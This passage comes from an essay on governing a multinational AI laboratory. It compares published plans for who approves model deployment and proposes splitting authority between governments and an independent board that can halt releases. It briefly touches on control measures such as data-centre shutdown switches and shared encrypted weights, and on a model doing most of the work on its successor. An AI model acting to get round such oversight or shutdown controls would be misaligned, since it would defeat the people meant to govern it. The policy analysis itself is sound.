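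On this view, shared power that is insulated from politics is justified by a purpose that elected politicians set in advance, and it becomes harder to justify as officials go beyond that purpose. A laboratory's founders could set the thresholds for ordinary models in advance, but not for a first transformative deployment. If they created no political body to make that decision, it might fall to the laboratory's managers in the same accidental way.

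### Who approves deployment in the published plans?

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed institutional blueprint. It proposes a laboratory for EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run together. A board of political representatives would approve significant decisions to scale up or release models. Votes would partly reflect each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority, whose size the founders would negotiate.

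Independent experts on a Scaling and Deployment Board would propose decisions on scaling and deployment, advise on them and audit safety. The laboratory's director would have no authority over these experts, but they would have no formal veto. Petropoulos and colleagues want politicians on the main board because they think a board that only looked neutral would invite covert influence. They would keep those politicians out of daily management so that countries couldn't steer money to their own industries.

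The research organisation Forethought bases its proposal on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The project would have nine founding members, and the United States would hold 52% of the shares. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including "when to deploy a model", would need two-thirds of the votes.

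The plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty leaves this out. Companies may buy up to 23% of the shares but can't vote. If they bought all 23%, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote. It could then approve a deployment without any ally under the draft treaty, but would still need five other founders under the summary's rule.

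Two proposals from 2023 leave the decision much vaguer. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, describe a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Before release, its first scientific results would have to be "verified to pose no safety risks", but the proposal doesn't name a body to verify this or a vote to approve the release. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, would let innovation proceed once "world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it is safe and beneficial. It doesn't specify what happens if the leaders and experts disagree.

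| Plan | Who approves deployment? | Decision rule | Role of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Political representatives of the members | Weighted supermajority for major decisions | Propose, advise and audit |
| Forethought's Intelsat-style project | Member governments | Two-thirds of votes; in the summary, also two-thirds of founders | A committee may decide when AGI exists |
| MAGIC | Not specified | None | Research; no stated role in approval |

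The plans also show why a treaty shouldn't fix technical limits permanently. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning outsiders from training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations. Forethought's draft, just over two years later, requires permission only above 10²⁷, a limit a thousand times higher. If the first limit had gone into a treaty that could be changed only unanimously, one country could have blocked any change. Forethought's draft would let two-thirds of the votes amend the treaty, and would replace the whole arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

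### Three ways to divide the authority

A laboratory's founders could leave every deployment decision to its managers under a treaty mandate, as the ECB's founders did with interest rates. They could keep every decision for the member governments. Or they could split the authority. Governments would set the risk limits, decide how to share the benefits and approve any transformative system, while an independent board would handle ordinary models and could order a halt.

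| Class of decision | Managers decide everything | Governments decide everything | Split authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routine release | Quick, if the treaty sets thresholds | Slow, and open to national favouritism | Board decides |
| 2. Release above a threshold | Managers judge their own product | Owners may waive safeguards for revenue | Board decides within governments' risk limits |
| 3. First transformative deployment | Unelected managers choose between values | Elected politicians choose, but may rush the tests | Governments decide; board can delay |
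| 4. Emergency halt | Quick, but managers may protect their project | Probably too slow | Board halts; governments must approve an extension |

Control by the managers works worse in a joint laboratory than in central banking. The laboratory's managers would have to inspect a model they had spent years on and wanted to succeed, whereas the ECB doesn't have to inspect a product it has built. The managers would also have to make the value choices of class 3 on behalf of countries that may disagree about them.

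Giving the governments control would solve the second problem but not the first. They would have paid for the laboratory, so they would own it as well as regulate it. Once a model existed, each government might be tempted by its share of the revenue to overlook missing safeguards. Ministers might also delay a routine release until a company from their own country was ready to use it.

The split works better because it separates the board from both the managers and the ministers. The board would need protections like the ECB's, including members who vote as individuals, long terms and a ban on taking instructions from governments. The ban should also cover instructions from companies, since Forethought's project would hire private developers. Governments would have to decide which countries received a new model first, because a board that chose between Canadian and Japanese hospitals would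 be distributing the benefits itself.

### The power to stop without the power to start

Under the split, the board could stop any release on its own, but a transformative (class 3) release would also need the governments' approval. It makes sense to require less agreement for a halt because governments can usually reverse one but may be unable to reverse a launch.

A second check also changes how often each mistake happens. Imagine 100 possible systems, half of them too dangerous to launch. Suppose governments approve 30% of the dangerous ones and refuse 20% of the safe ones, while the board misses 20% of the dangerous ones and objects to 10% of the safe ones.

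| Who must agree | Dangerous systems launched | Safe systems held back |
|---|---|---|
| Governments alone | 15 | 10 |
| Governments and board, with independent errors | 3 | 14 |
| Governments and board, with errors that overlap completely | 10 | 10 |

If the board and ministers made errors independently, the board would prevent 12 dangerous launches but cause four unnecessary delays. In practice, their errors would overlap because ministers would rely heavily on the board's test reports. Governments could reduce the overlap by paying a separate team to repeat the most important tests.

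As with a national body, the board's halts should expire after a set period, such as six months, unless the governments renew them. Governments might also be able to end a halt early, but only with a larger majority than a launch requires and a public statement of their reasons. As with Lohmann's override, these requirements would discourage governments from doing this routinely.

Ministers would need a mandate from their national legislatures, because a class 3 decision belongs to legislatures rather than to governments alone. In the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, Germany's representative must reject a new rescue loan unless the German parliament has approved it. A laboratory treaty could impose the same duty on every member's representative.

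### One release, step by step

Suppose nine countries own a laboratory that has just trained a model for medical research. The governments have agreed that, in tests, the model's safeguards must stop at least 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. They have also agreed that hospitals in all nine countries will get access on the same day and that the weights will stay on the laboratory's machines.

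The board's testers find that the model could help a novice make a weapon, so it belongs in class 2. The safeguards stop 970 of 1,000 test attacks, so the board refuses the release. The managers improve the safeguards, which then stop 994 attacks in a fresh test. The board approves access for hospitals without needing a vote by ministers.

Two months later the laboratory's engineers notice that the model is doing most of the work on its own successor. Four of the board's 11 members forecast that this could lead to a transformative system. The treaty lets a third of the board move a decision into class 3, so a majority can't avoid a political vote by calling the system ordinary. The board halts research on the successor the same day but lets hospitals keep using the model.

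The board then publishes its forecasts, including the disagreements, and shows how bad a disaster would have to be for waiting to be better. The nine parliaments debate the forecasts. A launch requires the support of six members holding two-thirds of the votes. Seven members holding 80% of the votes support it. One of the required safety tests is unfinished, so the board delays the launch for four months. The system passes the test, and a staged deployment begins.

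If only five countries had voted in favour, the launch would not have gone ahead, even if all 11 experts had considered the system safe. The governments might have refused because they had no plan for people who would lose their jobs, and safety experts have no authority to overrule a refusal made for that reason.

### Deadlock

Early international organisations required unanimity because people believed that no state should have to accept a decision against its will, according to *lit review of some international organisations*. Unanimity becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each member independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, nine members would all agree 39% of the time, and 27 members only 6% of the time. At least six of the nine would agree more than 99% of the time, so the voting rule greatly affects whether a decision passes. These figures are only a rough guide because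 governments influence each other.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a cleverer rule. Important decisions at Intelsat needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which meant at least some European support. For budgets, contracts, launches and similar matters, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

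A joint laboratory could use a falling threshold for budgets and perhaps for updating risk limits. It would be a poor rule for class 3, because a country that wanted to launch could wait 60 days for the others' objections to count less. If governments deadlock over a class 3 system, it should stay unlaunched, even though some people would miss out on its benefits. Split authority prevents that deadlock from stopping routine releases, since the board approves those without a vote by governments.

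Old risk limits could also become dangerous if governments couldn't agree on new ones. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that members approve a plan in advance that adds checks when models reach specified abilities. Members can often agree on such rules more easily before they know whose project the rules will delay.

### Members who leave to build alone

A halt would restrain a member only as long as that member preferred staying in the laboratory to building its own system. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communication for over a decade, but it faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, which took some of its business. A rival AI laboratory could restart the race that the joint one was meant to end.

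Petropoulos and colleagues propose suspending or expelling members that break the rules, but expulsion would not deter a country that wants to leave. Forethought's plan would make leaving harder. Members would ban frontier training elsewhere, and countries that defied the restrictions would lose AI-related trade. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to cooperate to unlock the model. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

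Those switches let each government stop a system on its own, but not start one. They mainly protect against an American takeover, but a single nervous or hostile leader might misuse one. None of these measures could prevent departing scientists from taking their knowledge with them. A country with enough chips and experienced staff could try to rebuild the model, and would be most tempted to do so when the board had halted a system that its government badly wanted.

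### A board that is too cautious

Blame for accidents could make any insulated official too cautious, especially members of this board, who could never take credit for launching a transformative system. Suppose members lose 1 unit of reputation for an unnecessary halt and 20 for an accident. They will order a halt whenever they think the chance of an accident is above about 5%. If an accident is only five times as bad for society as an unnecessary halt, they should order one only when the chance is above about 17%.

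Fear of blame could also make board members too bold rather than too cautious. A catastrophe might be thousands of times worse for society than a delay, but the most that board members can lose is their careers. Appointing less cautious people therefore wouldn't reliably correct the bias.

For ordinary models, governments could judge the board on unnecessary refusals as well as missed dangers. An outside team could retest a sample of the models the board had rejected, and the board could publish how long each decision took. These checks would work less well for a transformative system, because nobody could observe what a launch would have done. The main protection in that case would be the expiry date, which would force governments to decide whether to keep waiting.
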